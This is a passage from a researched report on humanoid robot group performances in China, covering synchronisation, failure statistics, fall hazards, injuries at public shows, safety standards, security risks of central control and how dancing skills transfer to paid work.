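Lateness has the same effect. Suppose one robot follows 2 metres behind another at 1 metre per second. If the robot in front sets off a second late, the gap shrinks to 1 metre. A delay of 6 milliseconds would shrink it by only 6 millimetres. Clock errors are therefore unlikely to cause a collision during a formation change, but a robot that stops to regain its balance could easily cause one.

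A walking robot also does not stay exactly on its line. Its trunk sways as it shifts its weight from one foot to the other, and each foot lands slightly off its target. Paths are rarely a whole number of normal steps long. A 3-metre path, for example, takes seven and a half steps of 40 centimetres, so the robot has to adjust its stride to end on its mark. It can correct these errors along the way if it receives good position data.

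Minimising squared distances discourages very long walks but may not make the longest walk as short as possible. A choreographer with little time between two formations might prefer to minimise the longest walk instead. The straight paths could then cross, so the software would need to check separately for collisions.

### Unitree's robots at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala

The best comparison with Jinan is Unitree's martial arts performance at China's Spring Festival Gala on 16 February 2026, because the company disclosed more about its method. Unitree told Global Times that a central control station sent paths and movement sequences to dozens of robots, which carried them out and monitored themselves. A robot that left its path could return to the formation on its own, according to the statement. The Global Times article was reposted in *2026 Year of the Horse*, a thread on Kung Fu Magazine's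 forum.

The gala robots found their positions with onboard lidar. According to Unitree's press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring*, the software combined the lidar measurements with data from the robots' body sensors and processed information about the surroundings hundreds of times a second. Lidar was probably easier to use on the gala stage than it would have been in a formation as large as Jinan's.

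Unitree's robots also moved much faster. At the previous year's gala, they made simple formation changes (CGTN, 2026) and walked slowly between positions. In 2026 they ran between formations at up to 4 metres per second, according to KrASIA's *After this year’s gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*. At that speed, a robot that is 100 milliseconds late is 40 centimetres behind, compared with 12 centimetres at the A3's usual maximum walking speed.

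| | Jinan, October 2026 | Spring Festival Gala, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 110 | dozens |
| Path planning | common planning for the group | paths sent from a central station |
| Positioning | UWB | onboard lidar and body sensors |
| Movement between formations | mainly walking | running at up to 4 m/s |
| Claimed synchronisation | milliseconds | milliseconds |

Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* includes the timing claim for the gala and reports that AI planned the choreography. As with AgiBot's claim, the article does not explain whether the milliseconds refer to the robots' clocks or their limb movements. Unitree wrote that it strictly controlled the synchronisation error.

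Jinan was the larger performance, but the gala was probably harder for each robot. Unitree had shown something close to Jinan's countdown months earlier. After the gala, more than 40 of its robots arranged themselves to spell out New Year greetings, according to Gadget Review's *Humanoid Robots Perform Perfectly Synchronized Lunar New Year Performance in China*.

Drone shows use many of the same methods on a much larger scale. Operators typically load each drone's path before take-off, and the drones use satellite signals for both position and time. In September 2024, a show in Shenzhen flew more than 10,000 drones from a single computer. Drones are easier to coordinate in some ways, because they have an open sky for RTK positioning, can pass above or below one another, and can hover while they wait. Even so, planning for 110 robots is well within what existing software can do, and getting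 robots on two legs to follow the plan is harder.

### Central scripts and robots that coordinate themselves

Robots can change formation smoothly by following separate scripts, so a smooth change does not show that they are communicating with one another. When something unexpected happens, robots that coordinate themselves exchange information and change their plans, while a robot on a fixed script keeps to its path even if a neighbour is in the way.

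*CAPT* includes a version of the second approach, in which no central computer assigns the places. When two robots come within radio range, they compare their positions and destinations, and swap destinations if that would reduce the sum of squared distances. The two robots on crossing paths in the earlier example would swap and walk straight ahead. The robots can thus avoid collisions without knowing the whole group's plan, although they may travel farther in total than with central planning.

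Unitree's system lies between these extremes. The central station sets where each robot should go, and the robot controls how it keeps its balance and returns to its path. LinkBots probably works similarly. AgiBot's phrase "common trajectory planning" suggests a central plan, and 浦东观察 wrote that the robots walked to preset places after leaving their cases. No report suggests that the A3s chose their own formations or exchanged places during the dance.

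Several other Chinese companies claim more independence for their robots. CCTV's *机器人走个方阵，有什么难的？* (2026) reported that 80 robots from Booster Robotics lined up and changed formation by themselves in August 2026. The short video mentioned communication between the robots but gave no technical details. Supercar Blondie's *China deploys unit of humanoid robots* reported that LimX Dynamics activated 18 of its full-size Oli robots together, and that they moved without preset paths or a person directing each step. The robots used LimX's software to avoid one another, but a central computer could still have planned their paths on the spot.

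UBTECH similarly claims in heise online's *UBTech* that its Walker S1 robots divide up and coordinate their tasks independently at the carmaker Zeekr's factory. But the system also has what UBTECH calls a "super brain", a large AI model that manages complex tasks on the production line. If the robots depend on this model for their assignments, they are still under central control, even though they work without human instructions.

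One way to test such claims would be to disconnect the central computer halfway through a formation change and put an obstacle on the floor. Robots that coordinate themselves should find new paths around it and one another. The obstacle is necessary because robots with only a stored script might finish the dance perfectly on a clear floor, but they couldn't coordinate a new plan.

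## Robot failures, and safety near the public

In a group dance, the most likely obstacle is a robot that has fallen over. No robot fell in Jinan, if the reports of zero errors from IT之家 and from 徐 and 张 are right. An error-free performance is much harder with 110 robots than with one, but it is weaker evidence about the next performance than it seems.

### Why large groups rarely finish intact

Let p be the probability that one robot completes the routine. If the robots fail independently of one another, the probability that all n of them complete it is pⁿ. For 110 robots with p = 0.99,

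0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33

A robot that fails once in a hundred dances would be dependable on its own, but a group of 110 such robots would finish the routine without a failure only about one time in three.

| Chance that one robot finishes | Chance that all of 10 finish | Chance that all of 110 finish | Average failures among 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.2% | 75% | 4% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 90% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.11 |
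| 99.95% | 99.5% | 95% | 0.055 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 0.011 |

The first row uses the rate from Guangzhou in 2017, when 1,069 of 1,100 small robots finished. For a 95 percent chance that none of the 110 robots fails, each can fail only about once in 2,000 performances.

Spare robots make a record attempt much more likely to succeed. If an organiser needs 110 finishers and each robot has a 99 percent chance of finishing, starting with 115 robots instead of 110 raises the chance of success from 33 to 99.9 percent, provided that the robots that fail don't knock over others.

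These figures assume that one robot's failure has nothing to do with another's. In practice, a radio fault, a badly placed UWB anchor, a slippery patch of floor or an error in a file copied to every robot could affect many robots at once. If c is the probability of a fault that stops the whole group, the chance of a clean run becomes

(1 − c) · pⁿ

With c = 0.02 and p = 0.999, this is 88 percent. Better robots could raise it to at most 98 percent, because the remaining 2 percent does not depend on the individual robots.

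Shared faults also change how failures are spread across shows. Suppose each robot fails in 1 percent of shows. If the failures are independent, about two thirds of shows lose at least one robot, usually one or two. If every failure comes from a fault that stops the whole group, 99 percent of shows have no failures and the rest lose all 110 robots. The second group would look far more reliable to most audiences, although each robot fails just as often.

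A single success therefore gives only a rough estimate of p. Even if failures are independent, 110 robots would all finish without a failure 5 percent of the time if p were 0.973, since 0.973¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the Jinan result rules out only values of p below 0.973. Each A3 could still fail in 2.7 percent of performances, only slightly less than the 2.8 percent failure rate of the $200 robots in Guangzhou.

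The A3 is probably much more reliable than that, but one dance cannot show it. AgiBot would need 59 clean runs in a row to show with the same confidence that the group succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. It has not published its rehearsal results, which would be more informative than the performance.

### AgiBot's claims about consistency and faults

Wang said in Jinan that deployed robots should work as soon as they are plugged in, run steadily and be quick to roll out in large numbers, like mature production equipment, and that deployment was not about spectacular stunts, according to 浦东观察. AgiBot and the press described three features that would help: uniform production, a way to cope with a lost robot, and robots that set themselves up.

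Uniform production should reduce failures. The dance provides some evidence that AgiBot's robots are alike, but it is a coarse test. A two-degree error at the shoulder moves a hand 70 centimetres away by only 2.4 centimetres, which few spectators would notice. AgiBot has not published its tolerances for joint zeros or torque.

Wang said that none of the robots was a specially tuned demonstration unit, but AgiBot could still have tested several hundred ordinary production robots and sent the best 110 to Jinan. A customer would learn more about quality from measurements of robots picked at random, ideally after some months of use.

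Uniformity reduces failures in individual robots but can make shared failures more likely, so AgiBot would need to test a new movement on a few robots before copying it to the rest.

于 and colleagues reported that LinkBots has a "fault compensation mechanism" (*guzhang daichang jizhi*, 故障代偿机制) that keeps the formation intact if one robot unexpectedly drops out. They described it as a solution to an industry-wide problem in which a single fault brings down the whole group.

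The Chinese word used for a robot dropping out, *diaoxian* (掉线), normally means losing a connection. A lost connection is fairly easy to handle if the robots store the routine, because a disconnected robot can keep dancing.

A robot that falls is a much harder problem. An A3 is 1.73 metres tall, so at a spacing of 1.5 metres, one that toppled sideways would land across its neighbour's place. The neighbour would have to detect it and step around it, or the system would have to stop that part of the group. The report by 于 and colleagues doesn't indicate that LinkBots can do either. "Compensation" might mean that other robots move to fill the gap, or only that they carry on.

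The performance does not show that this mechanism works. If the reports of zero errors are right, the mechanism was never used. AgiBot could test it convincingly by switching off a few robots in the middle of a formation change and publishing the video. As reported, the mechanism covers only the loss of one robot, so it would not help if the operator's computer or the positioning system failed.

AgiBot said that having robots leave their transport cases and find their places unaided greatly reduces the work of moving and setting up a large group. This is plausible, because each robot weighs 55 kilograms and moving 110 of them by hand would be a lot of work. However, the only evidence is the company's own description, which doesn't give the set-up time or the number of staff. Even if 99 percent of the robots managed it alone, about one of the 110 would need help, so someone would still have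 to watch them.

RFID世界网 treated the record as a bonus and long-term stability as the real test for large-scale sales. This view is reasonable, since none of the three claims comes with data from repeated use.

### Falling robots and emergency stops

The A3 Ultra weighs 60 kilograms and is 1.74 metres tall. If its centre of mass is at 55 percent of its height and ends up 12 centimetres above the floor, it drops 84 centimetres in a fall. The energy released is

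E = m · g · h = 60 × 9.81 × 0.84 ≈ 490 joules

which is as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5 metres. The ordinary A3 releases slightly less, about 450 joules.

If the robot falls stiffly, like a pole, its head hits the floor at about

v = √(3 · g · L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.74) ≈ 7.2 metres per second

or 26 kilometres per hour, where L is its height. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. An attentive adult could probably step away in that time, but a small child or someone in a dense crowd might not.

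The obvious safety measure, a button that cuts the power, can make a humanoid robot fall. It works well for a factory robot arm, which is bolted down and has brakes that hold its joints. A humanoid needs continuous active control to stay upright, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a robot component maker that takes part in the international working group on the subject. Without power, the robot's ankles and knees go limp and it collapses. Locking the joints would not help much, because a robot stopped mid-step with rigid legs also falls.

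Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled stop first. For a humanoid, a controlled stop means finishing or abandoning the movement, putting both feet on the floor, crouching or kneeling, and only then switching off the motors. This takes a second or two, during which the balance policy must keep working.

If a fault in the policy itself makes a robot thrash about, the robot may not respond to a command to kneel, and cutting the power may then be less dangerous. In a sensible design, the operator would try the controlled stop first. If the robot didn't respond, a separate circuit that doesn't depend on its main computer would cut the power.

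With 110 robots, the operator also has to decide how many to stop. Stopping one leaves an obstacle in a moving formation, but cutting power to all of them makes them all fall.

Distance is a simpler form of protection. A rough estimate of the space a spectator needs is

d = v · t + L + e

where v is the robot's speed, t is the time from the fault until the robot stops, L is how far it reaches when it falls, and e is the error in its position. Suppose the operator takes one second to react and the robot takes another to stop. With a reach of 1.7 metres and a position error of 10 centimetres, the distance is:

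- 2.8 metres at 0.5 metres per second
- 4.2 metres at 1.2 metres per second, the A3's documented maximum
- 11.8 metres at 5 metres per second, its advertised running speed.

This estimate does not come from a safety standard, and it assumes the spectator stands still. A child who runs towards the robot can use up the margin before anyone reacts, so a physical barrier is better than a line on the floor.

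### Injuries at public shows

At recent Chinese robot shows, robots have hurt more people with their arms and legs than by falling. In November 2025, a Unitree robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts demonstration at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei. She lost four teeth, according to *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. In *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 胡 (2026) reported that the staff running the demonstration had misjudged the safe distance. The dispute with the girl's parents was settled after more than nine months.

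In March 2026, four humanoids were performing on a stage in a shopping mall in Linyi, in the same province as Jinan. Staff had put up a cordon and warned people several times to keep back, but some children climbed over the cordon to touch the robots. A robot in the middle of a martial arts sequence hit one boy with its leg. An employee of the rental company told reporters that the robot could not stop a movement in time once it had received the command.

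Being unable to cut a movement short is a serious limitation in a robot that performs near children. Part of the cause may be physical, since a robot balancing on one leg cannot freeze without falling. But a robot can usually shorten a kick or put its foot down early if its policy has learned to do so, and a system that plays every movement to the end lacks that training.

The same month, a dancing Unitree robot in Shaanxi province hit a boy in the face with its arm. According to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026), the area was cordoned off, the boy was standing close by, and handlers rushed in to restrain the robot. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reported that the robot had not detected the boy and continued its routine.

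On 1 June, a robot, probably a Unitree G1, kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement venue in Xinjiang. There were no clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously harmed, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports.

It is often unclear how far a robot was at fault in an accident. On 3 February, a humanoid and an elderly spectator collided in a Chengdu mall and both fell. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) attributes the collision to a malfunction. Witnesses quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding* said the spectator had tried to avoid the approaching robot and bumped into it. Either way, the robot had come close enough to frighten someone. The spectator went to hospital and the organisers stopped the show.

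Only one of these cases involves a suspected radio problem. In April, a robot dancing at Xi'an Eurasia University pulled a student into an unplanned hug, and staff had to drag it away (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*). Nobody was hurt. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) lists interference from drone signals as the reported cause. That explanation is incomplete, because a robot that loses its signal should stop or continue its routine, and neither involves grabbing anyone. If interference was the cause, though, it could have affected every robot at the venue.

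Robots also break without hurting anyone. While teams prepared for two robotics events in Beijing in August, humanoids lost control, crashed into barriers and thrashed about, and one broke at the waist, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026).

These cases do not give an injury rate, because nobody has counted the shows that went well, and there must have been many. 胡 cited an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would exceed 10 billion in 2026. Unitree is the only maker named in these accounts in connection with an injury, but that may only be because so many of its robots perform in public.

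Ordinary precautions could have prevented most of the known injuries. A former rental operator told Hu that a new operator could learn the controls in an hour or two and needed no licence. Zhou Di, an engineer on an expert panel of China's science ministry, said that many shows do not reduce the robots' force or range of movement because organisers want an impressive performance. Emergency stop buttons may be out of reach, or operators may not have practised using them. Zhou recommended rigid barriers to protect against kicks and swinging arms, mandatory limits on force and movement, stop buttons within reach, and training for operators.

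Barriers are especially important for a robot like the A3, which has no lidar or depth cameras to detect a child who runs onto the stage. UWB wouldn't detect the child either, because it locates only objects that carry a tag. Reports of the Jinan event do not describe the barriers or the distance to the audience.

A lawyer told 胡 that the venue and the company operating the robot are usually liable for an accident, while the manufacturer is liable only if the robot was defective. This gives manufacturers less reason to prevent misuse than if they paid for every injury. Insurers offer cover for injuries to third parties but have almost no past claims from which to calculate a premium.

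Beijing's economic development zone is testing a stricter approach to commercial shows. Under its pilot approval scheme, safety officers attend the performance, and fixed venues get electronic fences that keep robots within the performance area. These fences depend on accurate position data, however. If a robot's position estimate puts it half a metre further from the edge than it is, it can walk half a metre too far.

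### Safety standards

Organisers of robot shows do not yet have an international safety standard for machines that balance. Work on the closest one, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025, according to Novanta. It covers robots that must actively control their stability, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

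Even after ISO publishes the standard, it will not cover a dance in front of an audience. It applies to industrial environments, which ISO's related draft *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. That would include a parcel warehouse but not a shopping mall.

A show is closer to the scope of ISO 13482, the standard for service robots in personal and commercial use. It deals with physical contact between people and robots. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a revised edition had reached the final draft by June 2026 and will replace the 2014 version.

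Work on safety standards for humanoid and legged robots moved slowly over the summer. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a guide covering five ISO texts meant to govern the safety of these robots, none of which ISO had published. The delay is awkward for companies that sell in Europe, where a new machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

An international standard for walking robots appeared around the same time, but it concerns performance. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) describes tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles, and a robot could do well in all of them and still be dangerous to people standing nearby.

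China moved faster with national standards. Its market regulator announced the first six for humanoid robots on 15 October 2026, nine days before the dance in Jinan, according to CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). They take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, covering general principles, perception, decision-making, motion control and task handling. The sixth is for simulation platforms on which companies can test robots under the same conditions. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) reported that all six are recommended standards, so companies can generally choose whether to follow them.

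Judging by their titles, as listed in 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准* (2026), none of the six standards is mainly about safety. They do include a speed limit for robots near people, which Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives as 0.5 metres per second. The article interviewed E Lei, who is responsible for standards at the organisation that led the drafting of the motion-control part. It calls the limit a "safety red line" but also describes it as a recommended maximum, which is weaker.

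The limit on walking speed would reduce the harm from a robot that walks into someone. A 60-kilogram robot has about 43 joules of kinetic energy at 1.2 metres per second and 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second. The limit would make little difference to a fall, which releases 490 joules even if the robot is standing still. It also would not prevent a kick from a robot dancing on the spot.

Other requirements cover response speed. The robot's body sensors must update at least 200 times a second, and it must calculate whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. A policy that runs 50 times a second, as Shehata's did, would just meet the second requirement. E said a robot with slower sensors could barely move, so these figures are closer to a minimum for walking than to a safety margin.

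The standards may still help with safety indirectly, by making companies' test results comparable. But the requirements Beijing Daily described apply to one robot at a time. A buyer of 110 robots would also want to know what happens when one falls among the others or the network fails.

### Security of robots under central control

徐 and 张 described the convenience of having one person direct a hundred robots from one computer. This setup also creates a security risk, because an intruder who took over that computer could give instructions to the whole group.

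Researchers have paid less attention to the cybersecurity of humanoid robots than to falls and collisions. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025, most of them on physical safety. The studies on cybersecurity increasingly covered the full range of possible attacks, secure real-time communication and the reliability of AI-based control.

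In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1. The flaw allowed someone nearby to take control of a robot, which could then spread the attack to others within radio range. Later that month, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them in updates.

Nothing links that flaw to AgiBot's robots, but it shows how a software weakness, like the radio fault in the earlier calculation, can make many robots fail together. Robots of one model usually run the same software and so have the same weaknesses, and in a dense formation they are all within range of one another.

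Storing the routine on each robot offers some protection against forged commands, because a robot that needs no instructions during the dance can ignore most of what it receives. It still has to accept an emergency stop, so that command needs protection. If a stop cuts the power, a forged one would make every robot collapse at once.

Robot makers can use familiar defences against intruders. The robots can reject commands and software updates that lack a valid digital signature, and the show can run on a separate network without internet access. Each robot's own controller can also enforce limits on force and speed that the central computer cannot change. A stop button wired into each robot works even if an intruder controls the network, but somebody would have to walk into the formation of 110 robots to press it.

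Customers cannot check from public information which of these defences LinkBots has.

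## Which abilities carry over from dancing to paid work

The Jinan dance is better evidence of a robot's value to a customer in some jobs than in others. A commercial stage show is nearly the same task. A robot that guides passengers in a station needs to walk but doesn't need the choreography, and one that sorts parcels needs almost none of the abilities the dancers used.

### Three jobs compared with the dance

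| Demand | Jinan dance | Stage show | Guiding passengers | Sorting parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | Fast movements on a known floor | The same, show after show | Slow walking among people | Little or none |
| Positioning | Assigned places, to about 10 cm | The same, at each new venue | Anywhere in a large building | Hands within about 1 cm of a parcel |
| Unfamiliar objects | None | Props, sometimes human partners | People, suitcases, pushchairs | Nearly every parcel |
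| Handling by touch | None | Little | Little | Constant |
| Decisions | How to stay upright | The same, and when to stop | What a passenger wants, which way to go | How to grip and turn each parcel |
| Hours | Under 6 minutes | Several short shows a day | Most of the day | A full shift or longer |
| Cost of an error | A failed robot in the count | A laugh, or an injury | A missed train, or an injury | A parcel to sort again, or a stopped line |

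A stage show differs from the record attempt mainly because it has to be repeated. If each robot had a 1 percent chance of failing in any show, a group of ten giving two shows a day would have at least one failure in about 70 shows a year. Some shows also put people among the robots. *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes eight Unitree robots that performed with Chinese street dancers in the final of *America's Got Talent*. If the robots in such an act follow a fixed routine, the human dancers have to do all the adapting.

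A station guide walks slowly or stands still, which should be easy for a robot that can dance. But the robot also has to understand questions in a noisy hall, have current platform information and find a way around luggage, none of which dancing requires. AgiBot says it is testing robots for visitor guidance and in transportation, according to eWeek's *China's New Humanoid Robot Isn't Showing Off* (2026). The ordinary A3 is poorly equipped to lead people through a crowd, because it has no lidar or depth cameras. It would also be slow. At 0.5 metres per second, the recommended maximum near people in China's new standards, a 200-metre walk takes almost seven minutes, compared with about two and a half for a person. A robot that stands in one place and points would probably be more useful.

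Robots don't even need legs to sort parcels. Łysoń (2026) reported in *45 humanoidalnych robotów dostało pracę na poczcie* that China Post uses 45 robots in Hangzhou from the Chinese company Robotera. They have a human-like upper body on a base, so they don't have to balance. They grasp small parcels, identify them, turn them the right way and reject odd shapes that could jam the sorting machine.

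Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks humanoids are rarely the right choice for a task today. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), Biswas said a wheeled robot is better at picking up and moving a block, because its base is stable and its movements are easier to plan. A humanoid also has to plan forces, velocities and accelerations.

### The debate over what a dance proves

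Lai Jianliang, chair of Jingye Intelligent, believes that shows help robots get into factories. His Hangzhou company prepares robots from Unitree and other makers for work in places such as nuclear power stations. *机器人“卖艺潮”的背后* (金, 2026), an article in Zhejiang Daily, reports his view that demand for performances improves motion control and key components and makes them cheaper. His company does not depend on selling shows, but it benefits from cheaper robots.

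Mistakes also matter less on stage. In *人形机器人为何热衷秀才艺*, a commentary for China's Economic Daily, 姜 (2026) pointed out that an audience may find a stumble charming, while the same mistake in a home or factory could do serious harm. Paid shows let companies improve unfinished robots while they are in use, and large orders bring down the price of parts. Entertainment is also a worthwhile business in itself. RFID世界网 thought that AgiBot's group control could bring in income more directly, through shows and parades, than the difficult solo stunts that companies used to display.

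Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, said in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that viewers wrongly assume a robot that dances like a person can do everything else a dancer can, and that some start-ups exploit this to raise money. Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is much harder than doing one backflip on a stage. He wants large numbers of measured trials in real surroundings. Both have a commercial interest in this standard because their companies work on robots that handle objects, but their objection still holds.

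It does not refute the narrower claim by Xi Yue, a co-founder of Robotera, that robot games and marathons test motion control and hardware, and that the hardware visibly improves every year. *机器人越来越会干活了，为什么大家还是爱看“打架”和跳舞* (秦, 2026), a report for the Shanghai news site The Paper, includes Xi's comments. Yet the robots that Robotera supplies to China Post have no legs, so better motors, joints and production methods can carry over to them, but skill in balancing cannot.

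People also disagree about the value of group control. Unitree has said that the system behind its Spring Festival Gala performance could coordinate several robots on a production line. Shen Yongsheng, general manager of the technology company Hangzhou City Brain, countered that some shows run on preset scripts and remote control. Shen said that older machine-control methods can handle this approach and that it could steer development in the wrong direction, but still regards shows as a cheap way to find faults.

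Both are partly right. Robots on a parcel line need to share out parcels that arrive irregularly and take over when a neighbouring robot jams, but they rarely need to move at the same instant. Synchronised playback would therefore not be useful there, but a tool that sets up 110 robots, monitors them and sends them software would be.

Wu Di, a researcher at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that a stage is an easy setting because the area is small, conditions are controlled and mistakes do little harm. If a screw breaks or falls on a production line, a robot may not be able to respond, and the whole line may stop. Companies can reduce this difference by preparing the workplace. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University noted in The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) that a factory can often make parts arrive in predictable positions, while a family home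 cannot. Some paid work can therefore take place in a prepared setting, as dancing does, but parcel sorting also requires robots to pick things up.

Data from shows also help with some jobs and not others. Xiong Youjun, who runs the Beijing humanoid robot innovation centre and is UBTECH's chief technology officer, defended robots built for the stage partly because they gather data for later products, but hoped that companies would turn to uses people urgently need. A dance produces data on joints, balance and falls, which help with the next dance and with walking, but none on how a cardboard box feels to handle. AgiBot gets data closer to what other jobs need from its robots at a theme park in Zhuhai, where it collects conversations and encounters that went badly and uses them for training. Those records should help a robot that guides people at a station, but not one that sorts parcels.

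Cai Ning, a public policy researcher in Zhejiang, acknowledged that public attention brings in investment and talent. But he warned that if every company chases quick money from shows, resources will shift from core research to marketing.

### Why handling is harder to train than dancing

Biswas attributes humanoids' recent progress to better hardware, better algorithms and training in simulation. Simulation has helped less with handling objects, partly because contact with objects is harder to simulate than contact with a floor.

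A dancing robot mostly touches one thing, the floor, and the simulator can cover the uncertainty by varying its friction. A robot that handles parcels touches a different object every few seconds. Suppose it holds a box between two flat hands, each pressing with force N. Friction supports the box only if

N ≥ m · g / (2 · μ)

where m is the mass of the box, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between the hands and the box. For a 1-kilogram cardboard box with μ = 0.5, each hand has to press with at least 9.8 newtons. For a slippery plastic package with μ = 0.2, the minimum rises to 24.5 newtons, so a grip that holds the first will drop the second.

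Pressing much harder every time would crush fragile goods. Small errors in position also cause large errors in force. Nobody would notice an error of 2 millimetres in a dance, but if the sides of a box give way by 1 millimetre for every 10 newtons, hands that are 2 millimetres too far apart press with 20 newtons less than intended.

Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid box, but a T-shirt modelled as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500, and the simulator also has to work out where the folds touch one another. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives the example of a robot separating two pieces of fabric, which it has to grip firmly enough to hold without distorting the material.

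Dancing is also easier to score during training than parcel handling. A recorded dance specifies the right pose at every moment, so the simulator can score the robot continuously. But a recording of someone picking up one parcel is a poor guide when the next parcel lies at a different angle.

Shehata trained a dance from a single 43-second video. By contrast, *Coordinating Humanoid Loco-Manipulation through Action-Conditioned Latent Foresight* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,600 demonstrations, recorded by people controlling a robot, to train a Unitree G1 on seven handling tasks. Recording demonstrations is slow even with *HumDex* (2026), a system for collecting them more efficiently. Sixty demonstrations of hanging up a towel took 53 minutes, and at that rate 400 would take almost six hours.

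Liu Lishang, who leads robot development at Jingye, estimated that a general-purpose model would need on the order of ten million hours of good data on physical interaction. Only about 500,000 hours, or 5 percent of that, existed worldwide at the beginning of 2026. Hurst thinks the idea that more data will solve the problem is fundamentally flawed, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also doubts that methods that worked for language will work for robots. The dispute is mainly about robots that can do any task, since more data clearly helps with a narrow one.

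### Experiments on handling objects

In recent trials, real humanoid robots usually completed simple household and warehouse tasks but failed far too often to work unattended. One of these trials tested λ₀, a model described in *Towards a General Humanoid Loco-Manipulation Model via Egocentric Whole-Body Human Data Pretraining* (2026).

| Experiment | Tasks on a real robot | Trials per task | Success rate |
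|---|---|---|---|
| *HumDex* | 5, including hanging a towel and opening a door | 30 | 63 to 97% |
| λ₀ | 4, including disposing of a bottle | 10 | 62.5% on average |
| Dong and colleagues, standard conditions | 7, including loading a washing machine | 10 | 85.7% on average |
| Dong and colleagues, unfamiliar conditions | the same 7 | 10 | 65.7% on average |

In *HumDex*, the task closest to parcel work was scanning and packing, which the trained robot completed in 20 of 30 trials. Even when a person controlled the robot, 6 of 60 attempts at this task failed, as did 10 of 60 at the towel task. Better decision-making alone would therefore not make these robots reliable. Their hands, sensors or the way the operator controls them also need to improve.

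Dong and colleagues' system evaluates eight sequences of movements at a time. For each, it predicts what the robot's camera would see about two thirds of a second later, and checks whether that brings the robot closer to its goal and whether the movements fit together. The robot carries out the first third of a second of the best sequence, then repeats the process. This method helped most with loading a washing machine, where the G1 succeeded ten times out of ten. The strongest rival system, GR00T N1.7, succeeded twice. When it failed, it dropped the T-shirt on the way, let go of it outside the drum or didn't manage to open the door.

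One part of this system comes directly from dance technology. Nvidia's motion-tracking policy, SONIC, moved the G1's body and kept it upright, while the new model chose the movements and controlled the hands. This is the best evidence that progress in dancing helps with other work, at least for robots with legs. It also shows that much remains to be done once a robot can balance.

To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers changed the objects or their appearance, position or orientation in ways that the task's demonstrations had not covered. Successes fell from 60 of 70 trials to 46. The robot sometimes adapted, for example by using its left hand when the T-shirt lay on its left, which no demonstration had shown. GR00T N1.7's successes fell from 49 to 34. These tasks were still familiar, and new tasks are harder. *Media Monitor* reported as a sign of progress that Physical Intelligence's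 π0.7 model had nearly loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which it had not been trained to do.

A small number of trials can make a robot look more dependable than it is. Dong and colleagues' robot succeeded in all ten standard trials on four of the tasks, but a robot that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed in all ten trials of a given task about 6 percent of the time. Counting partial success can also make a system look better than it is. λ₀ scored 80.4 percent for progress through its tasks but completed only 62.5 percent of them, and an unfinished task is of little use to a customer. It did much better in simulation, at 90 percent, but on different tasks.

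Attempts often fail at the grasp. In *HWAM* (2026), a new model completed 46.7 to 73.3 percent of its attempts, depending on which of three tasks it was doing. It scored lowest on collecting objects in a basket, where two older models scored zero because they never gripped the basket properly.

Touch sensors may help, and *Uni-VLaT* (2026) describes a humanoid that uses them across its whole body. The robot's tests include sweeping a thin card across a table, holding a basket while someone fills it and hugging a person. Any instability, emergency stop or unplanned human help counts as a failure, which is a sensible rule for a robot that is supposed to work alone.

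### Speed compared with people

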